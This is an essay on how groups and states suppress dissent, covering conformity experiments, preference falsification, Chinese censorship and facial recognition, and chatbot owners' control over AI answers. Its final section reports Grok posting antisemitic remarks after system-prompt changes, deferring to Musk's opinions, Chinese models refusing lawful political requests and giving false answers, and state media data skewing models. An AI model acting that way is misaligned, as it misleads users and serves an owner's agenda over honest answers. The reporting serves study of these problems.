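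Part of the majority's power was legal. Tocqueville thought nothing in a democracy could resist the majority, and that most American constitutions had deliberately made it stronger, for example by having voters elect legislators directly and for short terms. He worried more about its social power. An American writer could publish whatever he liked within limits that the majority set. If he went beyond them, nobody would burn him at the stake, but he would lose his friends and any hope of a political career, and people who privately agreed with him would keep quiet. Tocqueville thought this social pressure suppressed irreligious books more effectively than the Inquisition, which had never stopped them from circulating in Spain, because Americans no longer even wanted to write them.

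His most violent example came from Baltimore, and no ruler ordered any part of it. After a newspaper there opposed the War of 1812, a crowd wrecked its presses and attacked its editors. The militia ignored a call to protect them. Magistrates then put the journalists in prison for their own safety, but the crowd broke in at night and killed one of them. A jury acquitted the ringleaders.

Tocqueville argued from stories and conversations and had no way to count the opinions that Americans kept to themselves. He probably exaggerated. In the 1830s, crowds attacked the presses of antislavery campaigners, who were very unpopular, but the campaigners kept printing in large quantities. Tocqueville also noticed that the majority's rule was softer because the central government had few officials of its own and relied on towns and counties, which could carry out its decisions slowly or half-heartedly.

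### Wrong answers about the length of a line

The psychologist Solomon Asch measured how far a majority can influence one person. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how he seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were working for him. In 12 of the 18 rounds, those working for him all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant sat near the end, so he answered after hearing most of them.

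People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants went along with the majority's error in 36.8% of their answers. About a quarter never conformed, while more than four in ten did so at least four times, according to The Psychologist.

Participants facing a single opponent gave 3.6% wrong answers, those facing two gave 13.6% and those facing three gave 31.8%, but adding more opponents, up to 15, hardly changed the figure. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one of Asch's helpers disagreed with the majority by choosing a line even further from the correct length. When an ally joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had one. A majority may therefore have good reason to silence a lone critic who has persuaded nobody,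 because hearing one person disagree makes it easier for others to do so.

Asch interviewed the participants afterwards and found that they had conformed for different reasons. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Participants who believed the majority was right weren't hiding a dissenting view, so the 36.8% error rate overstates how much dissent the group suppressed. Participants also gave the right answer nearly two-thirds of the time, and Asch warned readers not to underestimate people's capacity for independence.

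Later researchers have confirmed the effect but found that its size varies. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that a country's level of conformity was related to how far its culture puts the group before the individual.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. With five helpers in each group, 33% of participants' answers were wrong, close to Asch's figure. When the researchers paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, errors fell to 25%. A franc is a small sum, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger reward would have removed the effect.

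The Bern participants also answered five political questions after hearing the helpers answer. When the helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, but only 29% wanted more power for unions when the helpers said that unions should not have it. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions, which is a rough estimate of the share of people who would have given whichever answer the group gave. Many of them may never have thought much about these questions. In an older and smaller study by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader also describe, only 19% of people answering alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, but 58% agreed under group pressure.

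### The club member who would not give way

Asch's helpers did nothing to anyone who disagreed with them. Stanley Schachter, another American psychologist, studied how a group treats a member who keeps disagreeing. For *Deviation, rejection, and communication* (Schachter, 1951), he set up 32 student clubs and placed three paid actors in each. The clubs discussed how to deal with a young delinquent named Johnny Rocco, and most members wanted to treat him kindly. One actor agreed with them throughout. Another first demanded harsh discipline but gradually came to agree with the majority. The third demanded harsh discipline until the end.

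Members directed many of their remarks at the third actor to try to change his mind. When Schachter then asked whom they would keep if the club had to become smaller, they ranked the third actor well below the other two. They also tended to nominate him for the least attractive committee. They treated the actor who had come to agree with them much better, which suggests that they minded the original disagreement less than the refusal to give it up.

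Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014. Groups again voted against the persistent dissenter, though the effect was smaller. The finding about committees did not replicate, and the original pattern of conversation appeared only as a trend. The evidence that groups exclude dissenters is therefore stronger than the evidence that they also give them the worst jobs. A student excluded from a new discussion club also loses far less than a scientist whose colleagues shut him out of his profession.

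### Enforcing a rule one does not believe in

People sometimes punish others for breaking a rule they privately dislike. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, suggest that people who have conformed only to fit in may worry that others can tell, and so criticise dissenters to look sincere.

They tested this with a wine tasting for 52 students, but lost the data for one. Each student tasted three samples. A and B came from the same bottle, and C was the same wine with vinegar added. Before giving a rating, the student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer program. All four praised A and rated B even lower than the vinegary C. After the student had answered, a fifth simulated taster disagreed, giving A and B the same high rating.

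Twenty-seven of the 51 students rated B below A. Some probably did so by chance, since 11 others rated B above A. All the students then graded one another's skill as tasters, half publicly and half anonymously. Those who had conformed graded the dissenter below the other tasters when their grades were public, but above them when their grades were anonymous. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter either way.

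In a second experiment, 76 students read a passage of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it an average grade between C and D. Those who had first seen four others praise it gave it about a B minus. Again, the more a student had conformed, the more she favoured the others who had praised the text over the one who had not. This effect was stronger when she graded the others publicly.

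These are small experiments with strangers, and the students risked nothing by criticising somebody. Willer and colleagues also inferred participants' private beliefs from the difference between their public and anonymous grades, rather than asking about them directly. In a pilot study with 18 people, when the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine, participants still rated it below the good one. People may need some doubt about their own judgement before mild pressure can move them.

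A third study tested whether criticising a dissenter makes someone look more sincere to others. Forty-five students read about a person who had publicly praised Sokal's nonsense text, then guessed how highly he privately rated it out of 10. Their average guess was 7.7 if he had also given a critic of the text a low grade, and 6.3 if he had graded everyone equally.

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, doubted that people are usually so trusting. They asked 509 Americans to read about a group of students discussing whether a college should ban alcohol. All but one of the students publicly opposed a ban, but readers learned that one of these opponents secretly supported it. When an administrator asked the students to judge one another's opinions, readers thought a student who condemned the open dissenter was more sincere than one who did not, which confirmed the earlier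 result. But when a student interrupted to condemn the dissenter without being asked, readers rated the likelihood that he secretly supported the ban at 6.0 on a ten-point scale, against 3.8 for the students who kept quiet.

So false enforcement seems to work best where everyone has to give an opinion. At a compulsory meeting to denounce a colleague, for example, silence looks like support for the colleague. In ordinary conversation a person can let a remark pass, and Kim and Zuckerman Sivan think fear of arousing suspicion may often leave norms underenforced.

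### How silence can end suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran defines *preference falsification* as misstating one's views in public because of social pressure. He set out its political consequences in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) and developed them in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people who hide an opinion gain acceptance or safety but feel the discomfort of lying. Speaking out becomes less dangerous as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will.

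Suppose ten people live on a street and all of them privately want to get rid of the head of the residents' committee. The thresholds on two such streets are almost identical:

| Street | Thresholds of the ten residents | How many speak out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

On the first street, the resident with a threshold of 0 complains at once. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins him. On the second street, one resident needs to hear only one other person, so she speaks too. That makes two, which is enough for the next resident, and so on until all ten have spoken. The only difference between the streets is that one person's threshold is 1 instead of 2. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd may riot when a similar crowd does not.

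An observer who asked the residents in confidence about the committee would find that everyone on both streets opposed it. She could not predict which street would revolt unless she also knew everyone's threshold, and residents may not know their own. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. In a survey taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it.

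The surprise fits Kuran's theory but does not prove it. By 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that he would not send troops to save the governments of Eastern Europe, which made protest safer for everyone at once. Many people might have protested even if they had paid no attention to one another. Thresholds are also very hard to measure before a revolt. After one, people who sincerely supported the old government have a reason to claim they always opposed it.

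Kuran also thought that preference falsification changes what people privately believe. If nobody argues against a policy in public, people growing up under it may never hear the objections. This would harm new ideas more than silence alone, because eventually no hidden opposition would be left to come into the open.

Preference falsification may help explain how a rule that most people dislike can spread. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated a population in which a few fanatics supported a rule and nearly everyone else opposed it. The rule could not take over when everyone could see everyone else, but it could take hold in one place and spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours. Adding links between distant people made its spread less likely. A simulation can show only that something is possible, but this one suggests that isolation helps an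 unpopular rule survive even if nobody deliberately hides information.

### Bands that hold down would-be rulers

In many small hunter-gatherer societies, nobody can give orders to other adults. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that members deliberately keep it that way. He collected reports from dozens of small societies and found that people responded to a man who boasted or bullied with criticism and ridicule. If he persisted, they disobeyed him, moved away, expelled him or occasionally killed him. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because the group's members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

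The anthropologist Richard Lee experienced a mild form of group pressure among the !Kung people of the Kalahari in the 1960s. He bought them a very large ox for a Christmas feast, and for days they told him that it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they belittled any hunter's kill to keep him modest, because a successful young hunter might start to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants.

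In these bands the would-be ruler is the deviant, and the rest of the band is the dominant group. Suppression here prevents power from concentrating, although elsewhere it has helped rulers keep it. It can also be cruel, since a band with no courts might kill someone wrongly suspected of sorcery as easily as a dangerous bully. Ridicule that stops a good hunter from becoming a chief may also give him less reason to hunt well.

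Another anthropologist, James Woodburn, offered a simpler explanation for equality in some of these societies. People who move often and store little food have no wealth to fight over, everyone can get food and weapons, and anyone who dislikes a bully can leave. The two explanations are compatible, but Woodburn's more easily explains why some societies lost their equality. When people depend on stored food, ridicule probably works much less well against a man who controls it. Fishing peoples on the north-west coast of North America, for example, lived in permanent villages, stored large amounts of dried salmon for the winter, and had nobles and slaves.

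### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used a program that finds papers on closely related topics to define the small fields in which each had worked. They then compared those fields after the scientist's death with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

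After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, compared with the other fields, while everyone else published over 8% more. A field that had produced 100 papers a year, 15 by collaborators and 85 by others, would then produce about 12 by collaborators and 92 by others. The total barely changes, but more of the work comes from people who hadn't collaborated with the scientist.

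Most of this increase came from newcomers to the field, and little from rivals already working there. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited, which suggests they were not just weaker scientists who moved in once the competition had gone.

Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that eminent scientists directly used control of journals and research money to keep rivals out, because very few of the scientists who died were editing journals or sitting on grant review committees. But fewer newcomers entered fields where the dead scientist's close collaborators held such positions, or where the remaining researchers worked closely together or agreed strongly on how to approach their subject. The economists think that outsiders are often reluctant to challenge a leading scientist while he is alive, and that his allies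 can sometimes keep a field closed after his death.

Researchers may be reluctant to compete with an eminent scientist even when nobody is suppressing them. A young biologist may avoid a topic because she fears that its leading expert will review and reject her grant application, or because she expects the expert to solve the interesting problems first. In the second case nobody has silenced her, and the study cannot cleanly separate the two. It also doesn't show whether science would have advanced faster if the stars had retired earlier, since many of them had built up the fields that newcomers later entered. Still, the comparison supports a weaker version of Planck's remark, that some good work is delayed until an eminent scientist leaves. A rise of 8% also means that outsiders were already publishing most such work while the scientist was alive.

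### When conformity is useful

Societies need a good deal of conformity. *Deviancy Aversion and Social Norms* (Gollwitzer, 2022) points out that norms of honesty, loyalty and reciprocity support large-scale cooperation. A scientist who fabricates data also violates his colleagues' norms, and they are right to discourage fabrication by refusing him jobs and funding.

It can also be reasonable to follow a majority's opinion. Suppose seven people each have a 70% chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge it independently, the majority will be right about 87% of the time, so someone who finds the others united against him should take that seriously. But if six of them copy the first, the group is right only 70% of the time, and its agreement is no better evidence than the first person's answer alone. Someone who hears only their answers cannot tell which has happened. Asch similarly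 wrote that society cannot do without consensus, but that consensus is productive only if each person contributes independently from his own experience.

Most challenges to established science are wrong, and scientists who gave them all equal attention would have little time for anything else. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of other scientists reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory the following year and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed while the room was dark. Blondlot kept reporting the same results. Physicists soon lost interest in N-rays without anyone having to ban them.

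Experts can also be wrong to reject an idea, and much then depends on what else they do to its author. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory, published in 1912, that the continents move. Wegener, a meteorologist, struggled to get a professorship in Germany, but the University of Graz in Austria gave him one in 1924, and he published four editions of his book. His critics had not stopped people from reading him, and geologists took up the idea again in the 1960s, when measurements of the ocean floor gave strong evidence that the continents do move.

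## Censorship and facial recognition in present-day China

The Chinese Communist Party has far more control over what people read than Wegener's critics had, who could refuse him a job but could not remove his book from the shops. The Chinese authorities can fine or close a website that breaks their rules, yet the party leaves a good deal of harsh criticism online. It also spends heavily on facial recognition, an advanced technology that helps the police identify protesters. China is therefore a good test of whether a state that suppresses dissent also holds back innovation.

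### What the censors delete

Chinese censors delete objectionable posts mostly by hand, usually within a day. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts wrote programs that downloaded posts before the censors reached them and later checked whether they were still online. In the first half of 2011, they collected about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 websites, on 85 topics ranging from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. They analysed a random sample of 127,283. Overall, censors deleted about 13% of posts.

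People tend to discuss a topic in bursts after something happens. King and colleagues identified the events behind 87 bursts and compared how often censors deleted posts during each burst with the usual deletion rate for that topic. When the event was a protest, or something else that might lead people to act together, the rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points. When it was a government policy, the rate fell by 1 point, and for other news it fell by 4. Censors also removed pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

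Some of the deleted posts had nothing to do with opposing the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy iodised salt because of a false rumour that it protects against radiation, and censors removed many posts about the rush. They also deleted posts on a local website supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed. King and colleagues think they did so because he had a record of organising people.

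Kuran's theory of revolutions helps explain this. If people are waiting for enough others to protest before they join in, news of a crowd is more dangerous to the party than a complaint about a minister. But under the same theory, the party also has reason to fear complaints, since they show each critic that he is not alone. King and colleagues suggest that the party tolerates this risk because it can learn from complaints which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and replace them before people protest.

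### An experiment with 1,200 posts

For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote their own social media posts, because downloading published posts could not reveal those that websites held back before publication. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. Some posts were about protests and similar events, including a village's fight over farmland taken for a golf course, while others were about matters such as a rental tax or fines for driving through yellow lights. For each event, Chinese speakers wrote posts for and against the government, and the researchers assigned the posts to accounts at random.

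Writing about a collective-action event raised a post's chance of being censored by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post supported or attacked the government made no clear difference.

Two-thirds of the sites used automatic filters, which held back 40% of all the posts. Nearly two-thirds of the posts they held never appeared. The filters were not good at finding the posts that censors wanted to remove, and were slightly more likely to stop posts that praised the government. They seem to have relied on keywords, which both supporters and critics use. Human censors then corrected many of their mistakes.

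King and colleagues also set up their own Chinese website, kept it closed to the public, and asked their software supplier how to censor it. The supplier offered a wide choice of tools, and other sites used very different ones. They concluded that the government was promoting competition and innovation in censorship technology, perhaps intentionally.

### The limits of tolerance

Later researchers doubted that the party was so tolerant of criticism. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 study and drew attention to consultation campaigns, in which officials ask the public to comment on a policy. A government that leaves up the criticism it requested may still delete unwanted criticism. Tai, another political scientist, concluded in 2014 that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy (quoted in *Dilemma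 of Criticism*).

Both studies by King and colleagues also measured only what happened to posts, not what happened to their writers. People who fear arrest may write nothing for censors to delete. That fear probably grew after the experiment, because China's highest court ruled in September 2013 that a defamatory post could bring up to three years in prison if 500 people had shared it. The studies are strong evidence that censors prioritized removing posts about collective action between 2011 and 2013, but they do not show that people could safely say anything else, then or now.

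### Students who did not look

Censorship could work even if people were able to get around it, as long as few of them wanted to. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and offered some of them free access to a service that bypassed China's internet controls. Nearly half of those offered access never activated it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

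For a few months, Chen and Yang also offered some students small rewards for answering quiz questions whose answers appeared in foreign news. The students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that censors had hidden, and became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. They passed on a little of what they had learned to their roommates, but not enough for the information to spread widely.

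The result supports Kuran's suspicion that silence eventually changes what people believe in private. People who have never read uncensored news cannot judge its value, so they do not look for it, and censors have little to block. Fear is unlikely to explain why students had stayed away, because those who received small rewards started reading and then continued, even though the rewards did not reduce the danger.

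Demand for uncensored information can also rise quickly when people lose something they already value. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showed in 2018 that when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users got around the block and then began to use other banned sites, including Twitter and Facebook. Censorship is therefore easier when people have not yet come to value what is being blocked.

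### Protests and police purchases

Police can use facial recognition to identify people who organise despite the censorship. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest led Chinese police to buy the technology, whether it then reduced unrest, and how the sales affected its suppliers. The study matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts and with software registered by 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

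Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest, about 18 incidents in a quarter, raised the number of police contracts in the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations. That is about 0.7 extra contracts per prefecture, compared with an average of 1.7. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. Suppose people in two similar cities are equally angry in a week when protests are breaking out elsewhere, and a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one of them. If police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition, the protest is probably the reason. This method gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but the exact size is uncertain because the calculation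 splits the data at random. Over 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24.

### Whether the technology reduces unrest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest increased when the weather favoured it. In prefectures where police had bought one standard deviation more of the technology, the increase was about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, it was smaller by half or more.

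Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that places with police AI were just richer or better run. But police did not buy the technology at random, and forces that bought more may also have used more informers or settled more grievances. The main estimate is also only borderline statistically significant in some versions.

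Censorship may also distort the unrest data, which come from news reports. Beraja and colleagues cite research that Chinese authorities do not generally censor news of local unrest. But King and colleagues found that social media censors deleted a much larger share of posts when the subject was a protest. If places with more police AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent fall in unrest would reflect less reporting. Censorship probably does not explain the whole fall, because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

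The technology also cannot prevent every protest. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks.

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of the change Stead and Hobbs fear, in which rulers need fewer people to carry out their orders. Rulers who use face-matching software depend less on street officers, who may sympathise with a crowd and hold back.

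### What the suppliers invented

Beraja and colleagues measured innovation by the software firms produced after their first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contracts, the firms had not been growing unusually fast.

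A police contract gives a firm money and data. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. A program trained on police records to match faces can also help a shop recognise its customers, so work on political control can lead to unrelated commercial products.

Winning any government contract might explain some of the increase, so Beraja and colleagues compared the police suppliers with firms that had won other public contracts in places with similar levels of unrest. The police suppliers produced about ten more products than these firms. After the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference shrank to four and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that large contracts are one way police demand helps firms, so this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. The police suppliers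 were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, although the researchers found only 176 export deals.

These purchases both reduced dissent and increased invention, which is evidence against the view that autocracy always stifles innovation along with dissent. Beraja and colleagues mention Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry as earlier cases in which an undemocratic state promoted technology that strengthened it. The Ottoman sultans' quick adoption of new guns fits the same pattern.

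But a count of registered software is a rough measure of innovation, and the researchers describe most of these products as small inventions. They found no sign that firms without contracts suffered, but they looked only at facial recognition, so they cannot tell whether police demand drew engineers away from other fields. They also could not compare China with a more democratic version of itself. They point out that American military spending helped create the internet, which suggests that a large and reliable buyer can promote innovation in democracies as well as autocracies.

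### Why a ruler buys one system and bans another

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the political replacement effect can explain these purchases if we drop its assumption that new technology never makes a ruler more secure. Suppose a ruler's advantage over his challengers is 0.3 on the model's scale, and two AI systems would each raise output by 10%. If he refuses either one, he has a 70% chance of staying in power.

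The facial recognition system raises the ruler's advantage to 0.45 and his chance of staying in power to 95%. Multiplied by the extra output, that chance is worth about 1.05 to him, compared with 0.70 if he refuses the system, so he buys it. He bans the other system, which answers any political question frankly and helps strangers with the same grievance find one another. It would reduce his advantage to 0.1 and his chance of staying in power to 60%, which is worth 0.66 even with the extra output, less than the 0.70 he gets by refusing.

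The ruler would buy the surveillance system even if it did nothing for the economy, because it would still raise his chance of staying in power from 80% to 95%. His chance if he refuses is higher here than when the system helps the economy, because citizens would not get a better economy by replacing him. So a ruler may want one invention and block another for the same reason, and both decisions may make him harder to remove.

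The same technology often both helps and threatens the Chinese Communist Party. Social media shows the party where people are unhappy, but it also lets protesters find one another. Censors try to keep the helpful uses and remove the threatening ones by leaving up many complaints and deleting news of protests. Chinese chatbots that refuse political questions serve a similar purpose.

### AI in censorship and policing since then

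In 2013 King and colleagues thought that no computer program came close to the accuracy of China's human censors. Language models have narrowed that gap because they can recognise unfamiliar ways of making a forbidden point. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a language model to use in finding sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police, so whoever built the system was looking for criticism as well as protest. TechCrunch could not establish who built it, and the leak does not show how widely it was used. Automated reading would still remove one reason for tolerating criticism, which is that human censors have time to check only so many posts.

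Non-autocratic governments also have an incentive to buy surveillance technology. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in countries with different kinds of government. They used investigations, audits and official documents to trace each system from first idea to current use, looking for features that could help officials coerce people or escape scrutiny.

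| System | Place | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data to pick out people as security threats | Simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom police detained |
| Sfera | Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay by face | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |
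| Lavender | Gaza | Recommends military targets to the Israeli army | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking a target |
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads vehicle number plates | Police often gave vague reasons for their searches |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Officers had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate |
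| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city dropped it |

Sania and colleagues found such features in all six systems and concluded that the type of government does not fully explain where they occur. This result is not very surprising, because they searched for features that assist authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later research. They also did not compare how many people each system harmed. A van that scans a British street and a platform that helps police send Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, to detention camps can both lack proper oversight without being equally dangerous.

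The evidence suggests that people can stop a bad system more easily in Amsterdam than in Xinjiang. Amsterdam published the results of its pilot and ended the project after tests for bias, while the authorities in Xinjiang published no pilot results and their system is still expanding.

However, democracy does not guarantee that anyone will stop a surveillance system. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses or residents' associations own many of the cameras. These owners and the police can get around state laws on the use of the data by sharing it informally. No single official controls the network, which makes it harder for one leader to use against opponents, but also harder for voters to shut down.

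## How owners shape what AI models say

The owner of a chatbot can shape the answers people receive, whereas a censor who uses a language model to read posts can only remove what others have written. People may never notice what a smooth answer leaves out. How much this helps a dominant group depends on how precisely owners can control their models' answers.

### Three places to intervene

Suppose the trustees of the allotment society launch a chatbot to advise members. They could influence its views in three places:

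1. *Training data.* A language model first learns from a very large collection of text. The trustees could use old newsletters from which they had already dropped the critic's letters.
2. *Further training.* Developers then train the model on examples of the answers they prefer. The trustees could supply answers that praise their favourite weedkiller.
3. *Standing instructions.* Before each conversation the model receives a text called a system prompt, which users normally do not see. The trustees could add a line telling it to recommend the weedkiller.

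Changing a system prompt takes minutes but affects only the service that uses it. Both kinds of training change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so their effects carry over when someone copies the model.

Outsiders can influence the training data too. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training collection for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then gave Llama 2, an American model, extra training on scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the time its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions were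 also more favourable in Chinese than in English. A government may therefore influence foreign models that it neither owns nor regulates, perhaps without trying to.

### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began to reply to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say who had made it. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that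 accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts.

Whoever made the May change could alter Grok's answers to a great many people at once, but did it so clumsily that users noticed within hours. A skilled propagandist would have had Grok raise the subject only where it seemed relevant.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction on 8 July. It later blamed a separate update, which had accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of the old instructions told Grok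 that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. xAI said these instructions had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Outsiders cannot check how much each instruction contributed. On either account, a short, general instruction had effects that xAI says it did not want. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

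The same week, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it first searched X for Musk's posts on the subject (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). In another test, 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

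Nothing in the system prompt told Grok to do this. xAI said that when someone asked the model for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked for the company's or Musk's instead. *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes xAI as saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The company later said that the searches had stopped. If xAI's account is right, a model can defer to its owner without anyone instructing it to.

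Grok has also contradicted Musk in public. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and accused Grok of repeating the established media. In July he complained, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense. If he was right, he was trying to use the second and third places of control to undo the effects of the first.

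Musk partly succeeded. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk said people had manipulated it with their questions. These episodes show that xAI could shift Grok's answers in a general direction, but they give little sign that the company could control how far the answers moved.

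### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Chinese developers work under much more formal pressure. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

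The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness of Chinese models cannot explain it. The only one of the four models that predated the rules had the lowest refusal rate. Pan and Xu caution that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals, since that model came from an academic group and may have differed in other ways.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused when asked in English.

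| Developers | Request concerns China | Request concerns a foreign democracy | Request concerns an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and recommended official channels. The American models were also more cautious about China, mostly when someone wanted to organise against the government, which they may have learned is dangerous there.

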